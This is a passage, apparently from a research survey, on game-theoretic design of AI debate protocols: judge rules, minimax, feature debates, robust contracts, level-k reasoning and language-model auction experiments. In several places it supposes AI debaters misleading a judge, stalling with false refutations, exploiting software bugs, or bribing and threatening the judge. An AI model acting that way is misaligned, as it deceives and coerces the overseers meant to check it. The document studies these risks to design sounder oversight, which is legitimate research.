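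The reason is that the judge also learns from the replies Bob didn't give. Suppose Alice argues 1. Bob would win by replying with 2, so if he replies with 3 instead, the judge can infer that aspect 2 favours Alice. Two aspects now favour her and one favours him, so she should win in three of the four possible states, all except the one where both remaining aspects favour him. If Bob replies with 2, the judge can infer that Alice had no unanswerable argument, and she should win in only one of the five states consistent with that.

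In these two exchanges and every other, the verdict the rule requires is also the more likely one given what the judge has heard. A judge who expects the debaters to play this way therefore has no reason to abandon the rule afterwards. But the judge and debaters could also settle into a different equilibrium with seven mistakes. Binding the judge to a published rule avoids that risk.

Glazer and Rubinstein also asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies they would find strongest. In one question, an opponent shows that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the student can answer with an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In a question about television schedules, 69% of 58 students thought a report on Wednesday was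 a better answer than a report on Thursday to an opponent's report on Tuesday.

A city's location has nothing to do with the quality of its schools, so we might call this a fallacy. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one. The surveys fit this explanation but don't test it, because they asked students to choose replies and did not measure what persuaded an audience. The students may also have thought that nearby cities make for a fairer comparison.

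Chen and Olszewski's *Effective Persuasion* reaches a related conclusion in a model where each debater tries to move the audience's beliefs. Under certain assumptions about the debaters' payoffs, including a form of loss aversion, the second speaker should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones.

### Simple rules and real judges

The rule with three mistakes is hard to state without listing the aspects one by one. In the five-city example, a judge might distinguish only the Far East from everywhere else. The best rule for speaking in turn then requires Bob to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule leads to seven mistakes. If Alice instead speaks alone and must name two cities from the same group, the rule still leads to only four. So the advantage of hearing a reply can disappear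 when the judge needs a rule that is easy to explain.

It is also unclear how these results extend to longer lists. Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, studied the one-speaker version for about 20 aspects. With 21 aspects in seven groups of three, a rule that requires all three aspects of any one group errs about 21% of the time. Among rules they generated at random, the error fell to about 8%, but the speaker had to present nine aspects and the rule listed about 100,000 acceptable sets of nine. They left debates in which speakers take turns for later work.

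AI systems that judge debates usually follow no published rule about which replies count, and without one the second speaker may have too great an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions before a weaker model. In some debates both sides wrote at the same time, and in others one side saw the other's argument before writing its own. Speaking in turn significantly favoured the second debater, who gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could measure bias toward one speaker but not how often the judge was wrong.

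For this reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous arguments and swapped the order in which the judge saw them. This removes the second speaker's advantage, but debaters must again guess the opponent's next argument. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule instead lets Bob hear Alice first and limits his advantage by accepting only one or two of his possible replies to each argument.

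## What the assumption of finite, discrete strategies does

The winner rules in the previous section assume a finite list of possible arguments. Even Heckett and Conitzer's small example with two economists has a payoff table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. Debates in ordinary language are far larger, and without a word limit they are infinite. Some standard results about equilibria depend on finiteness, but proofs of dominance often don't.

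### What finiteness guarantees

Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. But such a game may have no dominant strategy, as in matching pennies.

Zero-sum games have a further property, the *minimax theorem*, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x be a mixed strategy for Alice, y a mixed strategy for Bob, and u(x, y) her chance of winning. If both have finitely many pure strategies, then

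max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

On the left side of the equation, Alice commits to a mixture first, and Bob picks his best reply knowing the mixture but not which strategy she will draw from it. On the right, Bob commits first. Holzman (2023) explains in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* that knowing the opponent's strategy is normally an advantage, but that this advantage disappears once both players can randomise. The number on both sides of the equation is the value of the game.

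The altered table from the first section, in which Alice had a new way to mislead the judge, shows how this works.

| | Bob argues accurately | Bob misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice argues accurately** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Alice misleads** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Suppose first that nobody randomises. If Alice commits first, Bob matches her and she wins 50% of the time. If Bob commits first, his best choice is accuracy, and Alice then misleads and wins 60% of the time, so she gains ten percentage points by committing second.

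If Alice and Bob can randomise, it no longer matters who commits first. If Alice commits first and chooses accuracy with probability p, she wins 0.6 − 0.1p against an accurate Bob and 0.5 + 0.3p against a misleading one. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/4, where both equal 0.575. If Bob commits first, his best choice is his equilibrium mixture from the first section, accuracy three quarters of the time, which also holds her to 0.575.

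Each side's problem is a linear program. Alice chooses p to maximize v, subject to v ≤ 0.6 − 0.1p and v ≤ 0.5 + 0.3p. Bob's program is the dual of hers, so the two have the same optimal value by linear programming duality, the theorem also used to relate the two forms of fractional block sensitivity. von Stengel (2022) gives the argument for any finite table in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) lists a generally applicable method for infinite strategy sets among the problems that are only partly solved.

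The theorem also narrows the gap between a Stackelberg guarantee and strong soundness. Suppose that for every Alice who defends a false claim, including those who randomise, Bob has a reply that wins with probability at least 0.9. If the game is finite, he also has a single mixed strategy that wins with probability at least 0.9 against each of them. But the theorem doesn't limit the time needed to find or carry out that strategy, so the two guarantees can still differ for debaters with limited computing power.

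### A game with no best move

Suppose Alice and Bob each name a positive integer, and the larger one wins, with ties going to Alice. Switching to the next number up never hurts a player and sometimes helps, so every number is weakly dominated and none is dominant.

Randomising doesn't help. Suppose Alice names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If Bob knows this, he can name 11, and she wins only one time in 1,024. Naming 21 cuts her chance to about one in a million. He has no best reply, because a larger number always does better. Holzman shows that this is true of any mixture. If Alice commits to a mixture first, Bob can bring her chance of winning as close to 0 as he likes. She can bring it as close to 1 as she likes if he commits first, so the game has no value and no equilibrium.

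*All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) restores equilibria to this game by allowing generalised mixtures that give each integer zero probability. But the resulting payoffs can be anything from certain defeat to certain victory, so these equilibria predict very little.

If a judge always prefers the longer argument, a debate without a word limit becomes this game. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when their critic grew verbose and won on almost all problems. With such a judge, a word limit gives both debaters a dominant strategy, which is to fill the available space, but that strategy need not be honest.

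Infinite games don't always have this problem. Holzman considers a game in which one side wins and the other loses, together with every smaller game made by deleting strategies from it. He proves that the minimax equation holds in all of these games exactly when none of them has the structure of the larger-number game.

### Is a written debate finite?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a limit of 1,000 words, a debater has about 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible messages. The set is finite, so the theorems apply, but nobody can list it. If Bob speaks second, a full strategy for him assigns a reply to each of those messages. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) put the number of strategies in a debate at perhaps 2^1,000 and said that none of the algorithms in his book were useful for a game of that size.

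An algorithm can't carry out every mixture over so many messages, because most would take too long to describe. Chen and colleagues explain in their 2023 work on large games that it can play one message, choose evenly among all of them, choose from a short list, or combine these methods.

A short list is often good enough, though. Suppose Alice and Bob each send one message at the same time, and Bob picks his at random from a list of k messages drawn from his optimal mixture. By a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that his average payoff against a particular message of Alice's falls more than ε below the value of the game is at most e^(−2kε²). Alice has 10^5,000 messages, so at least one list works against all of them once k exceeds ln(10^5,000)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.05, that is about 2.3 million messages, which would fit on an ordinary computer. Finding the list is hard, because Bob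 has no feasible way to compute the optimal mixture it comes from.

A debater may also be unable to compute even one winning move. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, describe a game in which Alice names an integer and Bob wins if he can factor it. In traditional game theory, Bob always wins, and factoring correctly is a dominant strategy. In practice, Alice multiplies two large primes and Bob loses. Limiting her integer to 1,000 digits makes the game finite, but Bob still can't compute the table of factorizations.

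Fortnow and Santhanam respond by reducing each player's payoff according to the computing time the player uses. Under a natural assumption about the size of the reduction, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice has a winning strategy exactly when someone can quickly generate numbers that are hard to factor on average. The larger-number game also has an equilibrium in their model. Reducing payoffs for computing time thus helps ensure an equilibrium, as finiteness does in the standard theorems.

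### Debates that only reveal features

Restricting what the debaters can say makes debate easier to analyse. In the *feature debates* of Kovařík and Carey, the world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity that depends on these features, such as the probability that a claim is true. Each debater gives an answer, and a coin toss decides who speaks first. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The model leaves out lies about features, because the judge could check and punish them.

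The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the judge's final estimate minus her own distance from it. Each argument names one feature, so the arguments are discrete, but there are infinitely many of them.

If both sides argue optimally after giving their answers, the judge's final estimate takes one of two values, depending on whether the debater with the higher answer speaks first or second. Any answer in the range between these values is a best reply to every answer the opponent might give, so it is a dominant choice. However, the truth may lie outside this range.

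Suppose a claim is true only if four independent facts all hold. The judge gives each fact a 1% chance, and all four do hold. If each debater may reveal three features, Alice can reveal three of the facts while Bob reveals irrelevant features. The fourth fact stays unrevealed, so the judge gives the claim a 1% chance, and 1% is the dominant answer even though the right answer is 100%. If each debater may reveal four features, Alice can reveal all the facts, and the dominant answer is 100%.

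Kovařík and Carey prove this in general. If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all whatever the other does, so every optimal answer is true. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as possible. A liar can also stall by revealing a feature that seems to refute the honest debater, who must then use a turn to reveal another feature that explains it away.

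Shorter debates can still come close to the truth if the features are independent pieces of evidence, so that each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds start even, three features favour the claim by factors of 8, 4 and 2, and two count against it by factors of 4 and 2. All five features together give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. If each debater may reveal only two features, the judge hears the strongest two on each side and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. This is the only equilibrium answer, and it is about nine points from the truth.

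In such a debate, revealing her strongest remaining evidence is a best reply for Alice to any opponent whose choices don't depend on hers. It isn't dominant, because a dominant strategy must be a best reply to every opposing strategy, including a foolish one in which Bob helps Alice only if she opens with her weakest point.

Optimal answers also stay close to the truth when each feature matters less than the one before. Suppose moving the first feature across its whole range changes the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, with smaller moves having proportionally smaller effects. Each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature. By working through the digits in a suitable order, either debater can narrow down the answer without the other's help. Because each feature's influence is limited in this way, every optimal answer after 91 turns each is within 0.1 percentage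 points of the truth, even if the true answer depends on infinitely many features.

Kovařík and Carey also show that the wider the range of optimal answers, the more a debater gains by speaking last, and that the possible error is at least half the width of the range. If swapping the order of speakers changes the payoffs a lot, designers could take that as a warning that the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

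### Learning with an oracle

Chen and colleagues keep the full set of messages and ask how well a debater can learn by playing many rounds. They measure this by regret, which here means how much more the debater would have won over T rounds by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. Standard methods store a weight for every strategy, which is impossible in a game of this size. Chen and colleagues instead assume an *optimisation oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play in a single step. The idea is that an AI model could act as the oracle.

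Always playing the exact best reply to the opponent's past moves isn't enough. In matching pennies, suppose Alice always shows the side that Bob has shown most often. If Bob knows this, he shows the other side and wins every round, though Alice would have won at least half the rounds by sticking to the better side. She needs some randomness that Bob can't predict. In a large game with N strategies, no efficient method that uses only exact best replies can in general avoid regret on the order of √N, which is 10^2,500 for N = 10^5,000.

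A *smooth* oracle adds random noise to each strategy's score before choosing the best one, which keeps the expected regret to at most a constant times √(T ln N). Since ln N is about 11,500, if the constant is 1, the average regret per round falls below five percentage points after about 4.6 million rounds. When both debaters reach that level, each one's average strategy guarantees a result within ten points of the game's value.

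This guarantee assumes that the oracle can find the best reply. In a debate, that may mean finding the one false step in an obfuscated argument or factoring a large number, and an oracle that could do this would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. Hazan, who worked on the method, said the algorithm was not yet practical, but he thought ideas from it could improve debate.

Chen and colleagues tested one of these ideas with GPT-3.5. Two debaters argued over 100 reading-comprehension questions before a judge who hadn't seen the passage. Adding noise to the judge's scores and randomness to the debaters' wording made the judge choose the right answer more often (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because they tried three kinds of randomness and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Each debate also lasted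 at most five rounds, far too few to test the regret guarantee.

### Dominance without a list of strategies

A proof of dominance doesn't need to list the opponent's strategies. Bidding one's true value in a second-price auction is dominant even though bidders can name any of infinitely many amounts. Li and colleagues similarly prove that their bound on how often Bob catches a wrong answer holds "regardless of Alice's strategy", so it doesn't depend on how many messages she could write.

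Such a proof does need rules that limit what any move can do. In Li and colleagues' protocol, whatever Alice writes counts only as a set of sub-claims with true-or-false answers, which must pass fixed checks and, at the last level, match a human judgement. The proof assumes she can't influence that judgement. If she could mislead the human judge with a sub-claim, the bound would no longer hold, even if she had only ten messages to choose from.

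### Moves the designer did not foresee

A designer can limit only the kinds of influence that the rules cover. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters might exploit a software bug, or bribe or threaten the judge. They add that an empty threat works as well as a real one if the judge believes it. UK AISI asks whether robust mechanism design, the search for rules that still work when the designer's assumptions are partly wrong, can help with actions that nobody anticipated.

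A central result in this area, from Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), concerns a principal who pays an agent according to output. She knows some of his possible actions, each with a cost and a probability distribution over outputs, but he may have others. She judges each contract by its worst case over all the actions he might have. Both care only about their expected gains, payments can't be negative, and the agent breaks ties in her favour. If at least one known action produces more than it costs, no contract has a better worst case than the best *linear* one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

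For example, suppose the agent has a known action that produces 100 at a cost to him of 25. If he gets half the output, he gains 25 after his cost and the principal keeps 50. He will switch to an unknown action only if it also gains him at least 25. His half of the output must then average at least 25, so the principal's half must too. A half share gives the principal the best guarantee.

Now suppose the contract instead pays a flat 50 for any output of at least 50. The known action has the same result as before. But if the agent can also produce exactly 50 at no cost, he will do so and keep all of it, leaving the principal with nothing. Under a linear contract with share α, the principal always gets (1 − α)/α times what the agent is paid. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), this link is why an unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal.

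*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) notes that linear contracts also give the principal the best guarantee when she knows the cost and average output of every action but not how the output varies. She can sometimes do better by choosing the contract at random, as a player can in matching pennies. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the gain can be arbitrarily large, but that she should still randomize only over linear contracts. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), Carroll values his own result less as a literal model than as a way to make guarantees with very little information.

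This result is hard to apply to debate. The principal in Carroll's model can observe output and pay for it directly, but a debate designer wants true answers and can reward only verdicts, so a new way of winning may not make true answers more likely.

Another limitation UK AISI points out is that Carroll assumes no action can severely harm the principal. In the example with a half share, suppose the agent discovers a free action that produces 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise causes a loss of 1,000. Because he doesn't share the loss, he expects to gain 30 and prefers this action to the known one, but the principal expects to lose 370. One of UK AISI's open problems is to find the best mechanism when reducing the chance of such harm also makes the AI system less useful.

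## Level-k reasoning about an opponent

In a Nash equilibrium, each player predicts the other's strategy correctly. People playing a game for the first time often can't do this. The *level-k model* assumes instead that players reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 player follows a fixed habit, such as choosing at random, without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and plays a best reply. A level-2 player plays a best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. The level-0 habit is called the model's *anchor* because it determines what every higher level does.

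The best-known test is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. If level-0 players average 50, in a large group level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first-round guesses in Nagel's original 1995 experiments clustered near 37, which suggests that most people reason one or two steps. With an average of 37, the target is about 25, so someone who had worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have done worse than someone who picked 33.

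In the *cognitive hierarchy* variant, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) draws the levels from a Poisson distribution, as is usual. If the mean level is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player who knows these proportions expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7 instead of 22.2.

### Debating at the wrong depth

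Suppose each debater chooses one of three arguments that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, as in one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, and a coin toss settles ties. If level 0 always argues rock, then level 1 argues paper, level 2 argues scissors, and level 3 argues rock again.

Alice's best argument now depends on Bob's exact level. If he is level 0 and she knows it, she argues paper and wins. If he is level 0 but she takes him for level 1, she argues scissors and loses to his rock, so one extra step of reasoning makes her lose. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. Deeper reasoning didn't steadily improve results. The strategies that did best had a depth well suited to their opponents, and human entrants beat language models because their rules of thumb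 had a more suitable depth.

Knowing Alice's level isn't enough to predict what she will argue, because different models can give different predictions for the same level. The plain level-k model predicts that a level-2 debater will argue scissors. In a cognitive hierarchy with a mean level of 1.5, she expects her opponent to argue rock 40% of the time and paper 60%. She then wins 70% of debates with paper and 60% with scissors, so she argues paper.

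Whether a debater is honest can depend on her depth of reasoning in the same way. In the altered table from the first section, Alice had a new way to mislead the judge. If level-0 debaters argue accurately there, she misleads at levels 1 and 2, argues accurately at levels 3 and 4, and misleads again at levels 5 and 6.

A strictly dominant strategy removes this problem. It is the only best reply to any belief about the opponent, so every player from level 1 up uses it, whatever level-0 players do. In the first section's original table, where accuracy is strictly dominant, both debaters argue accurately at every level above 0.

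Level 0 is the exception because a level-0 player isn't replying to anything. A debater who misleads out of habit will do so under any protocol, and the protocol can only make her less likely to win when she does. In the original table, misleading cuts her chance of winning against an accurate opponent from 50% to 20%. Her opponent doesn't need to know about the habit to choose the best move.

### When dominance is only weak

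This result is weaker when several moves tie as the best reply to what a player expects her opponent to do. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the object at 30 and is sure her rival will bid 10. Any bid above 10 wins and costs her 10, so she has no reason to prefer 30 to 60. If the rival actually bids 50, a bid of 60 wins at a price of 50 and she loses 20.

The ties in Li and colleagues' debate protocol have a similar effect. If the level-0 Alice is honest, Bob can't beat her, so a level-1 Bob may check carelessly, and a level-2 Alice may then lie. Bob has no reason to check properly until level 3.

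The gap closes if players always allow for careless opponents. If level 0 chooses every available strategy with some positive probability, and players form beliefs as in the cognitive hierarchy, then everyone from level 1 up gives some weight to every opposing strategy, including those against which the alternatives do worse. A strategy that weakly dominates all the alternatives is then the only best reply. The plain level-k model guarantees this only for level 1, because a level-2 player is certain that the opponent isn't level 0. A designer could try to get the same effect in training by always keeping some randomly behaving opponents in the pool.

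### What a designer can achieve with level-k players

If players reason only a few steps, a designer may be able to achieve results that are impossible in equilibrium. In equilibrium, a designer can achieve only rules that are *Bayesian incentive compatible*. This means that when the designer applies the rule to players' reports of their private information, no player expects to gain by misreporting if the others tell the truth.

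De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, find that level-k players hardly change this limit. The designer in their model wants exactly one outcome for each combination of private information. An earlier version, *Mechanism Design with Bounded Depth of Reasoning and Small Modeling Mistakes* (2014), assumed that level-0 players tell the truth. Incentive compatibility was then necessary, and a strict form, in which misreporting always leaves a player worse off, was sufficient. The 2019 version allows any level-0 behavior and requires a slightly weaker form of the strict condition. Since ordinary incentive compatibility also allows truth and misreporting to be equally good for a player, the designer can achieve slightly less with level-k players than in equilibrium.

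Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, shows that this limit applies beyond level-k reasoning. A theory of behaviour may predict several ways of playing, depending on what players expect. Rubbini's condition is that for each type of each player, at least one of these predictions leaves that type with nothing to gain by imitating another, though the prediction can differ between types. But if the designer requires the same outcome under every prediction, all types compare the same outcomes, so the desired rule has to be incentive compatible. The limit does not apply to players who don't notice that they could gain by imitating another type.

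It also disappears if the designer accepts several outcomes. For example, suppose a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no equilibrium rule can make them trade whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade. Kneeland (2022), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, finds settings in which the level-k constraints are the same as the ordinary ones, but trade isn't one of them. Kneeland shows that efficient trade is always possible with level-k traders. Rubbini's analysis suggests that this is because efficiency determines who gets the object but not the price, so the designer can let different types expect different prices and give each type its own reason to be truthful.

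Crawford (2021), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, reaches a less optimistic result for the same problem. He considers rules that ask traders for their values and give level-k traders a reason to answer truthfully. If the designer can't observe the traders' levels, the best such rule is generally a posted price, where the designer names a price and the object changes hands only if both sides agree to it. Both traders then have a dominant strategy, which is to accept whenever the price leaves them better off than not trading.

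Kneeland's rule works whatever the traders believe about each other's levels, so the disagreement seems to come from Crawford's restriction on the rules. In equilibrium theory, this restriction doesn't limit what the designer can achieve, because the designer can rewrite any rule as a request for truthful reports. With level-k players, rewriting the rule may change what level-0 players do, and therefore what everyone else expects. Crawford adds that if the designer lets traders misreport, the best rules may be completely different.

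These results don't carry over directly to debate, because players' goals in these models depend on their private information, whereas debaters want to win whatever the truth is. If debaters could also make the same arguments with the same effect whether a claim was true or false, they would be playing the same game in both cases, and Alice would win equally often in equilibrium. Debate protocols avoid this only because the judge can check something.

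### Between dominance and equilibrium

A posted price prevents some useful trades. Suppose the price is 60, the object is worth 20 to the seller, and the buyer would pay at most 50. They can't trade, although both would gain from trading at 40.

Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, consider letting the seller lower the price. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the buyer would pay up to 80 and a 60% chance that he would pay only up to 50. At a price of 60, she gains 40 if she sells, but she sells only 40% of the time, so she gains 16 on average. At 50, she always sells and gains 30, so she lowers the price.

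The buyer still has a dominant strategy, which is to accept any price he is willing to pay. The seller doesn't, because her best price depends on what he might pay. But she only has to form a belief about his preferences and assume that he won't refuse a good offer. She doesn't have to consider what he believes about her.

Börgers and Li call a mechanism *strategically simple* if every player can choose well by considering the other players' preferences and assuming that they avoid weakly dominated strategies, without considering their beliefs. Every mechanism with dominant strategies is strategically simple. An auction in which buyer and seller name prices at the same time is not, because each side's best price depends on the other's price, which depends on what the other expects, and so on.

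The buyer's behaviour stops changing at level 1, and the seller's at level 2. A level-1 seller may still choose the wrong move because she is responding to a level-0 buyer, who acts out of habit.

Requiring strategic simplicity instead of dominant strategies can bring a large gain. If a vote has three or more options, voters may have any preferences, and every option can win, the only rules with dominant strategies make one voter a dictator. A rule can be strategically simple without a dictator, for example by letting one voter pick two options and the others choose between them by majority.

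In Glazer and Rubinstein's debate in turns, the debaters also don't need beliefs about each other's beliefs. Alice speaks first and knows Bob's possible replies, so she only needs to assume that he will play his dominant strategy. A protocol can therefore require very little guessing even when one debater lacks a dominant strategy.

### Do people recognise a dominant strategy?

The level-k model assumes that everyone above level 0 can find a best reply, but people in laboratory experiments often miss a dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, the dominant strategy is to bid one's true value. When Kagel and Levin ran such auctions in 1993, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% equal to it and 6% below, according to *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) reports that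 18% of 460 bids were exactly right, or 28% with an allowance of one token either way, and that 39% were too high.

The economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. To see that a true bid is dominant, a bidder has to compare her options for each possible rival bid. She doesn't need to do this if the auction is *obviously strategy-proof*. As Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain in *Engineering Simplicity*, this means that at every point where she might first abandon the recommended strategy, the least she can get by sticking to it matches or exceeds the most she could get by abandoning it.

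A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose the object is worth 30 to a bidder. The worst result of bidding 30 is that she loses and gains nothing, while the best result of bidding 40 might be that she wins at a price of 1 and gains 29. The comparison is misleading because a bid of 30 would also have beaten a rival who bid 1, but someone who doesn't think case by case may not notice.

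In an ascending auction, the price rises, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the last rival gave up. A bidder who values the item at 30 gains nothing by leaving at 20, and staying until 30 can't leave her worse off. Once the price passes 30, staying can't gain her anything, so she can decide when to leave without guessing what her rivals will do. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) notes that this format and the sealed-bid second-price auction are strategically equivalent if the bidders' values are independent, so the difference lies in how easily a bidder can see what to do.

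People do bid better in the ascending format. In Li's experiment, only about half of the sealed bids followed the dominant strategy. Shah and colleagues compare experiments by measuring the average distance from the theoretically correct bid as a percentage of the average correct bid. They estimate that this error was 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% in a closed ascending auction and 3.5% in an open one. They reconstructed these figures from published summaries, so the figures are approximate.

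Taking turns can also remove a dominant strategy. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) describes a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after another. Suppose the later bidders bid 0 unless the first one bids exactly 10, in which case they bid 9. If the object is worth 10 to the first bidder, she does better by bidding 11, because she then pays 0 instead of 9. Truthful bidding is no longer dominant because the later bids can depend on hers.

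Li's test also distinguishes among the debate rules in earlier sections. A debater's strategy that wins against every opponent is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win. Li and colleagues' honest Alice has such a strategy when their conditions hold, though she still has to trust the theorem.

Under Heckett and Conitzer's public ranking, an economist's best move still depends on the opponent. An economist's highest-ranked list might lose, while a lower one might win against a weaker opponent. The judge could fix this by reading the ranking aloud from the top. The first economist to produce the list just read would win. Producing the list wins immediately, so waiting can't do better. This would take far too long with millions of lists, but would work for a short ranking.

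### Language models in games with a dominant strategy

Shah and colleagues ran the same kinds of auction with language models. A first-price auction has no dominant strategy, because the best bid depends on the other bids. The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, on the percentage scale used above.

| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
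| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

The auction with a dominant strategy was much easier for people and for the three large models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini, which does reason at length, was almost perfect in both auctions, so a dominant strategy could hardly improve its play. The correct strategy in a debate is much harder to calculate, so dominance might still help such a model there.

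Zhu and colleagues studied why older models miss the dominant strategy. They gave each of three bidders a value between $0 and $49. All four models bid too low on average, whereas people tend to bid too high. The most common plan was to bid just under the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bid. An ascending format helped every model. Gemma 3 27B's average bid, for example, went from $5.30 too low to only $0.30 too low.

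Asking the models to think about their opponents raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Explaining what happens if a bid wins or loses, and that the bid doesn't set the price, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. That improvement was significant as one of four planned comparisons (p = 0.017), but not after correction for all twenty prompts in the study.

Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of $0.03 under the standard wording. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which was the wrong game. GPT-5 was unaffected. A debater might likewise miss a protocol's dominant strategy if it misunderstands the rules.

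Dominance also depends on what the players care about. In one experiment that Teo uses as a benchmark, four people each receive 20 tokens and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, so a player who contributes a token gets only 0.4 back. In a single round, keeping everything is strictly dominant for someone who cares only about their own earnings. People nevertheless contribute about half their tokens at first, then less over ten rounds. Teo's small Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions steady or raised them. We can't tell from such choices alone whether a player has missed the dominant strategy or values cooperation.

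### Measuring a model's depth

A game with a strictly dominant strategy can show at most whether a player reasons above level 0, because every level from 1 up makes the same move. Rock-paper-scissors is only slightly more informative, because levels 0 and 3 make the same move.

The guessing game is a better test of reasoning depth. According to Teo, a 2025 study found that leading models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3. *CHBench* (2025) estimates depth from models' choices in other games, using only levels 0 to 3. But the standard games may have appeared in the models' training data, and a low estimate may reflect how a model predicts others will play rather than a limit on its own reasoning.

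*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces four less familiar games in which each level, up to level 9 or 10, has its own action. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player requests 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

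When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. The models rarely miscalculated an individual best reply.

They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Even against the least random opponents, accuracy was only 10% to 18% in an auction where losers also pay and below 3% in a bargaining game, though it was 81% to 91% in the request game. Against level-0 opponents, the models typically reasoned several steps too far. The hard part for these models was working out what kind of opponent they faced, which a player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know.

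## Challenges backed by fines and deposits

Designers would use dominant strategies more often if more goals allowed them. With three or more possible outcomes and unrestricted preferences, only a dictatorship gives every voter a dominant strategy. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* dates to 1973–1975.

Restricting preferences allows more rules to be implemented in dominant strategies, as the second-price auction shows, but many useful rules still cannot be. For example, a contract might require a buyer to pay exactly what a good is worth to him. If the designer asks him for that value, he will always name the lowest believable one.

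A challenge procedure lets a claim stand unless another party disputes it, usually at a cost or against a deposit. The threat of a challenge is supposed to keep the person making the claim honest, but that person then has to predict whether anyone would challenge a lie.

### A buyer, a seller and a disputed quality

Moore and Repullo proposed the best-known mechanism of this kind in 1988. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains it with an example from Hart and Moore. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and seller both know the quality, but a court can't verify it. The designer wants them to always trade at the buyer's true value.

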